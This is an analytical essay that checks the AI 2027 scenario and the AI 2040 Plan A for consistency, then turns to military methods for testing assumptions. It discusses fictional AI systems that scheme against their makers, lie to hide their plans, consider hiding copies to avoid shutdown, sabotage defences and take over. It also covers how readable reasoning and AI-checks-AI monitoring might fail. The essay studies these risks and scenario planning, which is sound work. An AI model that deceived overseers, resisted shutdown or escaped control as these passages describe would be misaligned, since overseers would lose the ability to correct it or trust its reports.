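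The two endings of AI 2027 diverge because two members of a ten-person committee vote differently. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and fear of misalignment, but both exist before the split, so they cannot explain why the endings differ. The difference doesn't need an explanation, since a close vote can go either way, but the forecast does imply that the future of humanity could depend on who holds two of the committee's seats.

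### The five questions, system by system

The first table covers the shared part of the story and the race ending.

| System | Aligned? | Can people stop it? | Do people know whether it is aligned? | Whose instructions does it follow? | Do human decisions shape events? | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, late 2025 | Unclear | Yes | No | OpenBrain's and users' | Yes | "often sycophantic" |
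| Agent-2, January 2027 | Mostly | Yes, though OpenBrain cannot stop the stolen copy | No | OpenBrain's, and China's after the theft | Yes | "Mostly aligned. Some sycophantic tendencies" |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | No, but it is not scheming | Yes | No, though most insiders assume it is | OpenBrain's, except on honesty | Yes | "misaligned but not adversarially so" |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | No, and it is scheming | Yes | They suspect it is not | OpenBrain's, while it pursues its own plan | Yes | "all the evidence so far is circumstantial" |
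| Agent-5, December 2027 | No | Probably, for a few more weeks | They wrongly believe it is | It serves Agent-4 | Less and less | "the humans could still likely 'pull the plug'" |
| Consensus-1, 2029 | No | No | They wrongly believe it is | It serves the AIs that designed it | No | "To most humans, it looks like alignment was solved." |

The second table covers the slowdown ending.

| System | Aligned? | Can people stop it? | Do people know whether it is aligned? | Whose instructions does it follow? | Do human decisions shape events? | Passage |
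|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1, autumn 2027 | No | Yes | Yes, they know it is not | OpenBrain's | Yes | "it's still misaligned" |
| Safer-2, January 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The committee's | Yes | "transparent, aligned, and more capable than Safer-1" |
| Safer-3, February 2028 | Apparently | Probably | Mostly, with help from Safer-2 | The committee's | Yes, with its advice | "the safety case for it was good enough" |
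| Safer-4, April 2028 | Yes, by its own account | Only if it lets them | They disagree | The committee's | The committee's do | "Opinions are mixed on whether the AIs are actually aligned" |
| DeepCent-2, June 2028 | No | Doubtful | Chinese leaders wrongly believe it is | Its own goals | Less and less in China | "completely misaligned" |
| Consensus-1, from July 2028 | With the treaty | Not when it enforces the treaty | The AIs vouch for it | The treaty's | Within the treaty's limits | "taking precedence over any future orders or retraining attempts" |

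Most changes down each column have a cause in the text. For example, people lose the ability to stop Agent-5 because they give it more and more responsibility. Four details are harder to explain from the text.

The first is trivial. In the same month, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in the race ending and 500,000 in the slowdown ending.

The second is a matter of definition. The main text describes Agent-4 as misaligned "like all its predecessors", while an appendix rates Agent-2 as mostly aligned. Both can be true, because the main text counts a system as aligned only if it robustly obeys the Spec in all circumstances, which a flattering assistant does not. But a reader who takes "misaligned" to mean the same thing throughout would put Agent-2 and Agent-4 in one category, although only Agent-4 is plotting against its makers.

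Third, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and goes back to older models before it builds Safer-1. But a footnote says the researchers enlist Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, thinking they can keep Agent-4 under control. The two passages are compatible if that help came before the shutdown, which a few added words could clarify. The order matters because every later model in this ending descends from Safer-1. If Agent-4 was scheming when it helped train Safer-1, the reader needs to know why it did not sabotage the work.

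The fourth detail concerns the treaty. In July 2028 the two superintelligences plan hardware that can run only Consensus-1, but by August the new chips can run any "treaty-compliant AIs", and in 2029 a descendant of Safer-4 is advising people on their smartphones. Changing a few words in the July passage would remove the conflict. More importantly, Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it, and the treaty gives DeepCent-2 a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports all this accurately to the White House, which goes ahead. Human decisions still matter in this happy ending, but people cannot reverse this one. An appendix discusses at length whether the Oversight Committee will return its power to Congress and the public, but does not mention that neither could revise the treaty.

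### Using a misaligned system to build an aligned one

Safer-1 is misaligned because OpenBrain trains it in largely the same way as Agent-4. But it reasons in English, so the researchers can read its thoughts and would notice any substantial plotting. They use it for research and test which training methods give a model the intended goals. This produces Safer-2. Safer-2 then helps people check Safer-3, which is more capable and harder to read, and each later model checks the next.

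This is not contradictory, because a misaligned system can do useful work if people can check the work and stop the system. Kokotajlo and colleagues also have the extra safety slow OpenBrain down. Agent-4 could speed up research 70-fold, but Safer-1 speeds it up only 20-fold, so by December OpenBrain has lost its lead over China. OpenBrain recovers because it has five times as much computing power.

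The method depends on demanding assumptions. The thoughts that researchers read have to be the ones that determine what the model does. Choosing between training methods by reading those thoughts has to produce better goals, not just better-hidden ones. OpenBrain avoids training the thoughts themselves to look good for this reason. But it goes through many misaligned models before it finds one whose thoughts are satisfactory, which is a weaker form of the same pressure. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) whose author does not speak for the whole institute, says it would have been better if the scenario had flagged this danger more explicitly. Whether the weaker pressure would be enough to spoil the method is an empirical question, so the objection is about how likely the method is to work.

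The later steps are harder to reconcile with the first part of the story. There, Agent-3 fails to supervise Agent-4, partly because Agent-4's neuralese is as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people. Safer-3 has an advanced design similar to Agent-4's, yet Safer-2 can follow its thinking. Two details in the story could explain the difference. Safer-2 is aligned, so unlike Agent-3 it tries to give people an accurate picture. OpenBrain has also learned by then that Agent-4 had mostly solved the problem of reading a model's internal workings, and that people can understand Agent-4's discoveries. These causes are probably sufficient, but AI 2027 does not connect them with Safer-3.

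By April 2028, people in the slowdown ending of AI 2027 have much the same evidence about whether to trust AI as people in the race ending. In both, AI systems have written most of the case for trusting AI systems, and nothing terrible has happened. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the same words about both economies, saying that AI manages the transition "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced". The case for trust is sound only in the slowdown ending, because of what happened in the autumn of 2027. To find out which ending it was in, a government would have to review the records of how the first models in the series came to be trusted, because it could not tell from its economy.

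In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". They call it their best guess at how people could muddle through, given luck, a great deal of alignment research and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Part of the luck is that Agent-4 is caught scheming before the two endings split, since they think it very plausible that nobody would have caught it. In another appendix, they say that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the whole story more optimistic.

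### An AI that waits to be shut down

MIRI is harsher in its commentary, calling the race ending the only realistic path and finding "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown, most of them political. Because national leaders are used to managing people, MIRI expects them to respond to a warning by demanding better oversight and to miss the need for a different kind of AI. It thinks a country that went back to an older model would fall behind, and that if both countries paused, enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere and carry on. It also finds the calm American election of 2028 hard to believe.

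All of these are claims that the story is improbable. The story also partly answers the second, because OpenBrain does fall behind and needs its rivals' computing power to catch up.

Another of the commentary's objections comes closer to identifying an inconsistency. In its September 2027 section, *AI 2027* suggests that Agent-4 has little reason to escape from its data centre, since it will gain more responsibility as long as it appears aligned. The commentary replies that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and could foresee that people might shut it down, as they do in the slowdown ending, so it should have hidden copies of itself elsewhere as a precaution.

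Comparing the two endings strengthens the objection. Before the split, Agent-4 already runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate in the race ending that it could probably break into the servers it runs on. In the slowdown ending, it has lost the trust that gave it a reason to wait, yet it mostly keeps to its assigned tasks until OpenBrain shuts it down.

A footnote offers part of an explanation. Individual copies of Agent-4 do not mind being shut down, because it happens to them all the time. Only the collective wants to survive. By cutting the shared memory, OpenBrain may therefore break up the collective, which alone would have resisted. However, the copies can still message one another in English, and they keep lying to protect the secret, so they evidently still share some purpose. Kokotajlo and colleagues also give three reasons why a system like Agent-4 might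 try to escape, and say that they could be wrong.

In the slowdown ending, therefore, Agent-4's incentives change but its behaviour hardly does, and the scenario doesn't fully explain why. One more sentence could do so. For example, Agent-4 might have considered hiding copies in September and decided that the risk of discovery was too great.

### Defences that stand still

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that the race ending contradicts itself. He says the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it was. Yet by 2029 the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing, and people can upload their minds to computers. Buterin argues that a civilisation that can do this should also be able to protect itself against an engineered disease.

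Buterin's example uses technology that already exists or is in development. Better ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. He makes similar arguments about software, which AI could largely clear of security flaws, and about persuasion, against which people could use AI advisers loyal to them. He does not expect humanity to win outright, but he thinks a powerful AI might decide not to risk an attack that had a high chance of at least partly failing.

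Kokotajlo (2025) replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody in the race ending learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, so the only superintelligent systems are misaligned. Those systems would develop the protective devices and sabotage any that threatened their plans. A rival whose aligned AI was six months behind would probably lose.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked in the same discussion how the AI could withhold good defences without arousing suspicion, since OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for their 50 best ideas and see which ones the AI had missed. Kokotajlo compared the staff to the public today, most of whom do not want AI companies to gain unaccountable power but cannot agree on which missing safeguards are evidence of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought OpenBrain's staff would have much more influence over their own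 AI than a few campaigners have over a company. Kokotajlo granted that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI.

This exchange largely answers the charge that the race ending is inconsistent. Cures can exist without defences if people depend on the same group of AI systems for both, and those systems have a reason to supply only the cures. Buterin assumes that the world's second-strongest AI would be on humanity's side, but in the story that AI is Chinese, also misaligned, and a party to the bargain.

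His objection that the ending is too neat is stronger. Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be "a lot less... clean", perhaps more like a messy war, and said he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the story short. He still thought humanity's position would be grim by then.

Kokotajlo's reply also fills a gap that Buterin did not mention. In August 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals together hold about half of the world's computing power for AI, and their models are roughly six months behind OpenBrain's. The government merges them into OpenBrain in the slowdown ending, but they disappear from the race ending without explanation. He suggested that the leading AI might arrange a merger or drive them out of business with better products. Either would work, but the scenario needs one, because these companies are the most likely source of an independent defence.

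### Building a successor, and killing everyone

Gatlen, a blogger who studied the scenario at length, asks why Agent-4 would want to build Agent-5. Agent-4 is the most powerful system in the world, and a successor with slightly different goals could push it aside, as it plans to do to people. Gatlen puts the chance that Agent-4 could align a successor well enough within a month at 7.4%, and the chance that it would believe it had done so at 21.3%. Otherwise, he expects Agent-4 to stall.

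Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipate some of this. In an appendix, Agent-4 holds back on research that would lead to its replacement by something it does not control. It also has advantages that its makers lacked. At 60 times human speed, each of 300,000 researchers does five years of work in a month. Agent-4 can trust its own work, whereas OpenBrain cannot trust Agent-4's, and it can build copies of itself into its designs. It also gives Agent-5 a simpler goal than its own, to make the world safe for Agent-4. If it stalled for long, people might notice and retrain it. For both people and machines, aligning a more capable system is hard and takes a lot of trustworthy work, but Agent-4 has far more of that work available. Gatlen's objection is about probability, and he says himself that his precise percentages are only intuitions.

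Gatlen also doubts that the American and Chinese systems could make a deal, because the weaker one could not tell whether the stronger was cheating in the design of their joint successor. He suggests that they might prefer a lottery. If open conflict had a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving the American system in charge and a 10% chance of leaving the Chinese one in charge, they could agree to delete one at random, with the American system having an 80% chance of surviving. But neither could be sure that the loser would be deleted, so the lottery also needs a way to enforce agreements. Kokotajlo and colleagues have the two sides replace their hardware gradually, so that a side that broke the agreement halfway through would have to fight part of its own infrastructure. This makes breaking the agreement dangerous, but it doesn't fully address the risk that the stronger system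 could hide flaws in the successor's design.

AI 2027 explains why DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain even though a small lead leaves other American companies hopelessly behind. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and its spies keep relaying technical secrets until August. This answers the further charge that the scenario treats OpenBrain's competitors inconsistently.

The final step, in which Consensus-1 kills everyone, is important but has too little support. Consensus-1 finds people "too much of an impediment" to its factories and laboratories. But in a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if Agent-4 wanted to preserve the Earth, it could get its materials from Mercury and the asteroids instead. The killing therefore depends on the premise, stated in an appendix, that the systems care nothing at all about people. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that they think it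 "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care to some extent. If it did, the same events could end with people alive but powerless, which would still be a catastrophe. In its commentary, MIRI agrees that people would lose everything, but doubts that a system with no rivals would need a biological weapon.

*AI 2027* bases its most memorable event, the extinction, on an assumption that the writers consider uncertain and mention only in an appendix. This doesn't make the extinction inconsistent with the rest of the story.

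### A treaty that needed an invention

*AI 2040* has a main scenario, Plan A, and several shorter alternatives. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree in Plan A to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and to verify that both comply. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander calls Plan A a "wish list".

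The team had to add a crash programme to develop the verification technology that its treaty relied on. An appendix to *AI 2027* helps explain why the technology was needed. The simplest agreement to verify is one in which both countries switch off their AI chips, because inspectors can see that the chips are off, but this is extremely expensive. An agreement that lets the chips keep running needs some way to show what they are doing, such as tamper-resistant devices that report on each chip. Plan A allows a great deal of computing to continue, so it needs this harder kind of verification.

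The repair removes the contradiction but adds new assumptions. Somebody has to pay for the programme before any treaty exists, so some of the political will must exist earlier than in the draft. The programme must also succeed in time. If it takes three years longer than planned, either the treaty is late or the two countries sign an agreement they cannot check.

In *AI 2027*, verification is much less of an obstacle. By December 2027 both governments have been working on the mechanisms, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call the main problem political. The difference is justified because superhuman AI is doing the engineering by then, and that help isn't available in Plan A.

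The two texts differ most on the political problem. In *AI 2027*, the American government turns down a pause because it is ahead. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. In Plan A, the same government signs an agreement. A forecast and a recommendation can differ this way without contradiction, but the *AI 2040* announcement presents the plan as plausible, so an auditor should ask what would change the president's mind. Part of the answer is that the plan gives up less than a full halt would. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks if they want the abundance. A president who believed this would have much less to lose by signing. He would also have to believe in the danger, but the president in *AI 2027* hears about that danger too.

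### How long alignment takes

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 aligns its successor to itself in about a month. In the slowdown ending, people and AI together produce an aligned Safer-2 about three months after shutting down Agent-4. Plan A allows a decade for proceeding cautiously.

These figures could all come from one set of beliefs. A forecast of how people might narrowly avoid disaster would naturally assume that alignment is fairly easy, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call their assumptions optimistic. A plan should also work if alignment is hard. The slowdown ending doesn't contradict Plan A, because Kokotajlo and colleagues don't expect three months to be enough.

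The alternatives to Plan A are harder to compare. The most prominent is Plan S, a longer and stricter halt. If ten more years of research make alignment more likely, thirty would seem to make it more likely still. One critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* argued for such a halt, suggesting that people could use the time to raise human intelligence and then leave the problem to wiser successors. A co-author replied that smarter people might also build superintelligence sooner, and that better public debate or reliable lie detectors could also prepare the world, but conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

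The rule that time helps appears to apply to both plans. The choice between them depends on other premises, especially how long a treaty can last. One participant in the discussion said that Plan A assumes any slowdown will eventually collapse, and so aims for only as much delay as alignment research can use. If that is right, the treaty in Plan S might not last long enough to provide the delay the plan promises.

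But we cannot confirm this from the shorter scenarios, which their author explained contain less detail and trail off "ambiguously rather than driving to a specific concrete outcome". An auditor filling in an assumption table would have to leave blank the entries for whether alignment succeeds under Plan S. Because only Plan A has a finished ending, and a happy one, a reader who compares the endings could easily conclude that it works better, although its authors never show this.

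### A more efficient algorithm

Plan A relies heavily on controlling large data centres. A commenter on *AI 2040* objected that somebody might discover a much more efficient way for machines to learn, which would let superhuman AI run on modest hardware. Inspectors at the large data centres would then be watching the wrong places. He proposed restricting access to the knowledge, with security clearances for researchers and penalties for sharing advances, as the United States has long done with sensitive radar technology.

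The reply was that Plan A already includes "significant attempts to slow down algorithmic progress". One of the plan's authors saw some benefit in stricter rules and was open to them if governments had the will. But he thought such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the arguments that a system is safe. Plan A instead requires AI research to be public.

Another participant pointed out a problem with the stricter version. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and one laboratory discovered an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would have it. Each could then run it without the other being able to tell. The commenter accepted that this would still be very bad news, and said the main benefit of secrecy was to delay the discovery.

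The dispute is about an assumption that *AI 2027* also makes, that research speed depends on computing power. Its appendix on treaties therefore tolerates a few hidden data centres in both countries. A secret site with 5% of the previous computing power could do research at only about 5% of the previous speed. This holds if the hidden and legal sites use equally good methods. If only the hidden site had an algorithm a hundred times as efficient, it could do research faster than the previous speed.

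How worried we should be depends on where such algorithms come from. One participant thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, in which case the inspectors would be watching the right places. Another first dismissed the danger, then noticed that Plan A holds back algorithms while letting computing power grow, so a breakthrough would have more hardware to run on than in a world that restricted chips. A third preferred a variant with tight limits on chips and few on algorithms, and thought it might gain 15 to 30 years.

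Plan A never claims that limits on computing are enough, so the objection does not reveal a contradiction. It does show that the plan would need a way to notice an unlucky discovery before anyone uses it. Openness helps with this, but it also lets everyone else learn how the algorithm works.

### The calendar so far

The AI Futures Project estimated in February 2026 that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in July it raised the figure to about 75%. The slower pace did not greatly surprise the scenario's writers. One of them, commenting on *My AI predictions for 2027*, said that the scenario had been roughly an "80th percentile" prediction for speed, meaning there was about a one in five chance of faster progress. Alexander credits the scenario with foreseeing the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026, but he is a co-author and therefore not a neutral judge.

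So far, these grades measure only speed, not whether the control premises hold. Nobody will know whether a company would shelve a model it suspected of scheming, or whether an aligned model can check a stronger one, until someone faces those situations.

A slower pace can still create inconsistencies, because some dates in the story, such as elections, cannot move. The Oversight Committee's vote comes 30 months after the scenario's publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, it would come after 40 months, in August 2028. At 65%, it would come after 46 months, in February 2029, after a new president has taken office. In both cases, Safer-4 would arrive after the November 2028 election. In the slowdown ending, that election is the main test of the committee's restraint, because the committee could use a superintelligent campaign adviser to pick the winner but chooses to give both parties equal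 access. Anyone who stretches the scenario's dates would need another reason to believe that the committee can be trusted.

*AI 2027* puts superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At the July pace it would arrive in about November 2028, but *AI 2040*, also published in July, puts it in 2030 if governments do nothing. The two dates are compatible if *AI 2040* assumes that progress will slow down, or if 2030 is closer to its median forecast than to its single most likely year. The difference matters to governments because it determines how much time there is to invent the verification technology.

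## How military planners test assumptions

Plan A depends on an invention that may arrive late. Armed forces often face similar uncertainty, because they commit money and people decades ahead based on guesses about enemies, allies and weapons. They have developed several procedures for finding the guesses that matter most.

### Load-bearing assumptions

Around the end of the Cold War, the research institute RAND developed a way for the US Army to test the assumptions behind its plans. Army planners had been extrapolating trends to a single likely future when the Soviet bloc collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting from an existing plan and identifying the assumptions it depends on.

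Military planners count any assertion about the world that underlies a plan as an assumption, even if everyone regards it as a fact. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" rests on indirect measurement, though it sounds like a fact. OpenBrain's assurance to the government that Agent-1 is aligned is the same kind of assertion.

An assumption is important if its failure would force the organisation to change its plans significantly. Dewar calls such assumptions load-bearing in his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which has the same title as the report. An assumption can matter a great deal to an organisation without being load-bearing. The US Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies and spent heavily on preparing for this, but it would have operated in much the same way without them. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because its concept of operations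 relied on them. In *AI 2027*, the assumption that researchers can read Safer-1's thoughts is load-bearing, because the slowdown ending depends on it. The number of copies of Agent-4 is not, since the story would hardly change if there were 500,000 instead of 300,000.

Dewar and colleagues look for unstated assumptions behind the choices in a plan. A promise to train excellent soldiers reveals little, because no army would choose to train bad ones. But planners who emphasise attack over defence must believe something about the world that makes attack the better choice. Similarly, a government in an AI scenario that lets AI systems check other AI systems must believe that the checkers will report honestly.

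The team tried this on a draft of the Army's future doctrine and agreed with its writers on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 stated and eight implied. Of the nine examples in the report, only the implied ones were arguably important. This is a single case, but it suggests that auditors should spend much of their time on a scenario's unstated assumptions.

### Finding what could go wrong

The next step is to find the vulnerable assumptions, those that a plausible event could make false within the period the plan covers. To keep experts from extrapolating from the news, the RAND team asked 16 colleagues, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's role had become.

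The questions showed which changes the experts considered both possible and important. One was whether the United Nations had become a cohesive body with enough military power to enforce its decisions. If so, the Army might no longer play the main part in keeping the world stable, although its doctrine assumed it would.

Scenario reviewers could easily run the same exercise. Someone who woke up in 2040 and wanted to know whether people controlled AI might ask, "Has anyone overruled a leading AI system on a major decision this year?" If the reviewers can't answer that question from the scenario, its author has probably left out a premise about control.

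Dewar and colleagues matched possible changes to assumptions through discussion, and acknowledged that they had no systematic procedure for this. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment chooses threats more systematically, using morphological analysis. Its analysts describe a threat by features such as who is behind it, what they want, and what methods and means they use. They group the workable combinations of features into a few classes and develop detailed scenarios from these. This approach records an actor's goals separately from its means, whereas GO-Science's Security scale combines what AI systems pursue with whether people can stop them.

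### Signposts, shaping and hedging

Once planners know which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable, they choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. They plan shaping actions to keep the assumption true, or to make it false if they prefer that. They also plan hedging actions to prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails.

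Dewar and colleagues illustrate this with a story from Peter Schwartz, who once led scenario planning at Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform off Norway that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to limit Soviet supplies to 35% of their market, but a political thaw could end the agreement. Shell's planners therefore listed the people who might lead a reforming Soviet government, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and the economists who might advise them. In 1985 Gorbachev brought one of those economists to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

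Shell had already hedged by trying to cut the platform's cost and, unlike its competitors, declining to buy other oil companies at high prices. When the oil price fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. This is a success story told by someone who worked at Shell, so it is weak evidence that the method works in general.

The RAND team recommends that planners find good hedges by writing a vivid story in which the assumption has already failed. Planners then have to treat a possible failure as certain and work out how they would respond. An AI company could use the two endings of *AI 2027* this way, since each describes what follows from a different decision about a suspect model.

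An organisation can't take every precaution at once, so planners decide which ones can wait. They can delay a precaution if a warning that the assumption is failing would come early enough for the precaution to take effect. If there will be no warning, they can delay it only if they could still act in time after the failure. In all other cases, they should consider acting now.

The table below applies the method to one assumption in Plan A. The signposts and actions are illustrations and do not come from *AI 2040*.

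| Step | Application to Plan A |
|---|---|
| Load-bearing assumption | When the treaty takes effect, inspectors can tell what working AI chips are doing |
| How it could fail | The verification programme runs late, or a new algorithm makes small hidden sites powerful |
| Signposts | Independent testers keep defeating the devices; modest hardware matches last year's largest systems |
| Shaping action | Governments pay for several competing designs |
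| Hedging action | Diplomats prepare a simpler treaty under which the chips are switched off |

Suppose failed tests would give one year's warning, but the simpler treaty would take three years to negotiate. The warning would come too late, so diplomats should start preparing the treaty now.

A signpost has to be unambiguous and genuine. When officers and analysts explored a world in which the Army had turned away from international peacekeeping, they could not find any single event that would clearly signal its arrival. Dewar and colleagues expected ambiguity to be a harder problem for the Army than deception. Deception could be the harder problem in AI scenarios, because a misaligned system may be able to manipulate the evidence. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's quick fixes make the warning signs disappear while Agent-4 remains misaligned. A company that used those signs as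 its signpost would conclude that the danger had passed. Auditors should therefore prefer signposts that would be hard for an AI system to fake. A system could fake good answers in a safety test more easily than a record of people overruling its advice.

### Shorter checks

American intelligence analysts use a quicker procedure, the Key Assumptions Check. It addresses a problem in the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. A US commission, quoted by RAND, concluded that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions".

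*A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA manual of analytic techniques, divides the check into four steps. First, analysts write down their current judgment. Next, they list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgment to hold. They then ask why each premise must be true and whether it would remain true under all conditions. Finally, they keep only the premises that the judgment needs and note what could make each one fail.

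The manual illustrates the check with the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when many people assumed that the killer was a white man acting alone and driving a white van. The killers were two Black men in a blue car. People could have seen that the evidence for the van was weak, and that a search limited to white vans might miss the killers, without guessing the truth in advance.

US joint planning doctrine, which applies to all the armed services, requires an assumption to be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue", as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*. Requiring assumptions to be essential keeps the list short, and the realism condition discourages planners from assuming a difficulty away. In the happier ending of Take-off, for example, the assumption that the AI systems turn out benign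 is essential, but the authors would still need to show that it is realistic.

There is little direct evidence about how well such procedures work. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, reported that techniques of this kind had received little systematic evaluation. Dewar and colleagues thought that nothing could prove a planning method's worth in the short term, and judged theirs by whether planners found it useful. This is a low standard, since planners might find a method useful merely because it makes them feel thorough.

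### Red teams and red cells

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) distinguishes a red team, which challenges an organisation's plans, ideas and assumptions, from a red cell, which adopts the viewpoint of an adversary or another important party and may play that role in a wargame. In the review protocol described earlier, the reviewers who estimate the probability of each premise act as a red team, and the one who plays the AI system acts as a red cell. A scenario needs both because a red cell may exploit a weakness in the plan without noticing that the premises contradict each other.

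For an assumptions review, the red team marks the stated assumptions in a document and then looks for implied ones. Phrases such as "typically", "experience has shown" and "would have to be" often give them away. For each assumption the team asks, among other things:

- How confident are we, and on what evidence?
- Could it have been true in the past but not now?
- When might it be invalid, and could that happen?
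- How would the plan have to change if it were wrong?

The team then rates each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported. The planners monitor or investigate the caveated assumptions. They re-examine the unsupported ones and adjust the plan. An AI scenario's assumption table could include the same ratings.

The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a team of four to eight members, ideally six, that mixes experts with intelligent outsiders who don't know the subject. The team also needs a sponsor who has the authority to commission the work and is willing to act on it. Outsiders have no stake in the plan, but the planners may resent them, and an unscrupulous sponsor can use them to attack a rival's work. The ministry also warns against devil's advocates whom nobody takes seriously. Their objections don't really test the plan, but people may trust it more because it seems to have survived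 them.

Formal red teams take time and money, so the 2021 edition concentrates on a "red team mindset", in which people use quick versions of the techniques on their own work. In April 2026, the UK Resilience Academy's *Red Teaming Handbook* notice still recommended the handbook to all government departments. Self-criticism is better than nothing, but people can't easily question an assumption that everyone around them shares. The ministry has also had a more independent check. In 2023, its Office of Net Assessment and Challenge was giving independent advice directly to the defence secretary, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023).

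### The Pentagon's shared scenarios

In the 1990s, each American armed service made its own assumptions when working out which forces it needed, and these tended to favour the forces it already preferred. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary from 2001, so had no common basis for choosing between buying more ships and buying more fighter aircraft. In 2002 the Pentagon introduced a system of shared scenarios, Support for Strategic Analysis, to provide that basis. For each threat, three offices were to produce an outline, a plan for how American forces would fight, and a detailed list of the units required.

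*Defense Strategy* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the system had not given leaders the analysis they needed. Officials took one to two years to build and approve the detailed list for a single threat, and the finished list was hard to vary. The office responsible stopped making new lists in 2012, and the military's Joint Staff stopped writing the plans in 2015. The services kept using the old plans and adapted them to newer intelligence, so their results were no longer comparable.

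Long AI scenarios carry a similar risk, because changing one premise can mean rewriting many pages. British departments that adapt GO-Science's set may also make their results harder to compare, as the health department probably did when it redefined Security.

The auditors also found that the services generally hadn't tested key assumptions. All four tended to assume that their forces would be highly ready when a war began, although GAO had reported in 2018 that rebuilding readiness would take at least four years. Officials said that the services feared bolder analysis would put their own forces at risk. The services had also used their part in developing the scenarios to include the major forces they favoured, so analysis based on those scenarios supported the forces they already planned to have.

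Testing assumptions was useful when leaders ordered it. The Air Force compared different rates of buying F-35 fighters and found that it could reduce risk by keeping the rate steady instead of raising it. It could then spend the savings on munitions. But the guidance usually encouraged such tests without requiring them, and the services had few analysts to spare.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations, but argued that its system was poorly implemented rather than fundamentally unsound. It added that the services routinely tested assumptions for their own use. GAO replied that important assumptions remained untested. Even where the services had run their own tests, these would not help a defence secretary who never saw the results.

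In 2021 the deputy defence secretary created an Analysis Working Group with authority to assess any analysis behind major decisions. A February 2022 memo told organisations to examine variations on the common scenario, offer more than one option and highlight their key assumptions. GAO has since closed all three of its recommendations as implemented. It describes new rules and updated scenarios, which are progress, but gives no example of a service changing its plans because an assumption failed a test.

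### Millennium Challenge 2002

Independent opponents are useful only if the organisers let them win. In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with live troops. It involved more than 13,000 people and cost about $250 million. It partly tested new ideas for using superior information to defeat an enemy quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

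After the American side sent an ultimatum, Van Riper decided to strike first. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side could not intercept them electronically, then launched cruise missiles and a swarm of small boats. In the simulation, he sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers restored the fleet and continued. This was defensible because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise later stages of the campaign. But the organisers then restricted the opposing force, telling it to expose some of its air defences and not to fire on aircraft bringing in airborne troops. Van Riper stepped down as the opposing force's commander during the exercise. Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in its report that the restrictions had eventually scripted the outcome.

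The simulated losses showed that the American plan depended on two assumptions, that the enemy would communicate in ways Americans could intercept and that it would wait to be attacked. They did not prove that a real fleet would have sunk. The later American victory could not show that the assumptions were safe, because the organisers had stopped the opponent from exploiting them.

The same thing could happen in a game about AI. Suppose the player acting as the AI system escapes on the first morning, and the facilitator cancels the escape so that the diplomats can practise negotiating a treaty. The diplomats may still learn a lot, but nobody should cite the treaty's success as evidence that people could have contained the system. The organisers should publish the original result along with any rules they changed afterwards.

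### Borrowing these methods for AI scenarios

Signposts are the easiest of these methods to borrow. Each load-bearing premise needs a date or threshold at which the authors would reconsider it, and someone to watch for it. Dewar and colleagues point out that the planners are often not the right people to watch. The Army's planners cared about foreign weapons, but intelligence agencies could monitor them better. For Plan A, a technical agency could track the verification devices while a research institute tracked the efficiency of algorithms.

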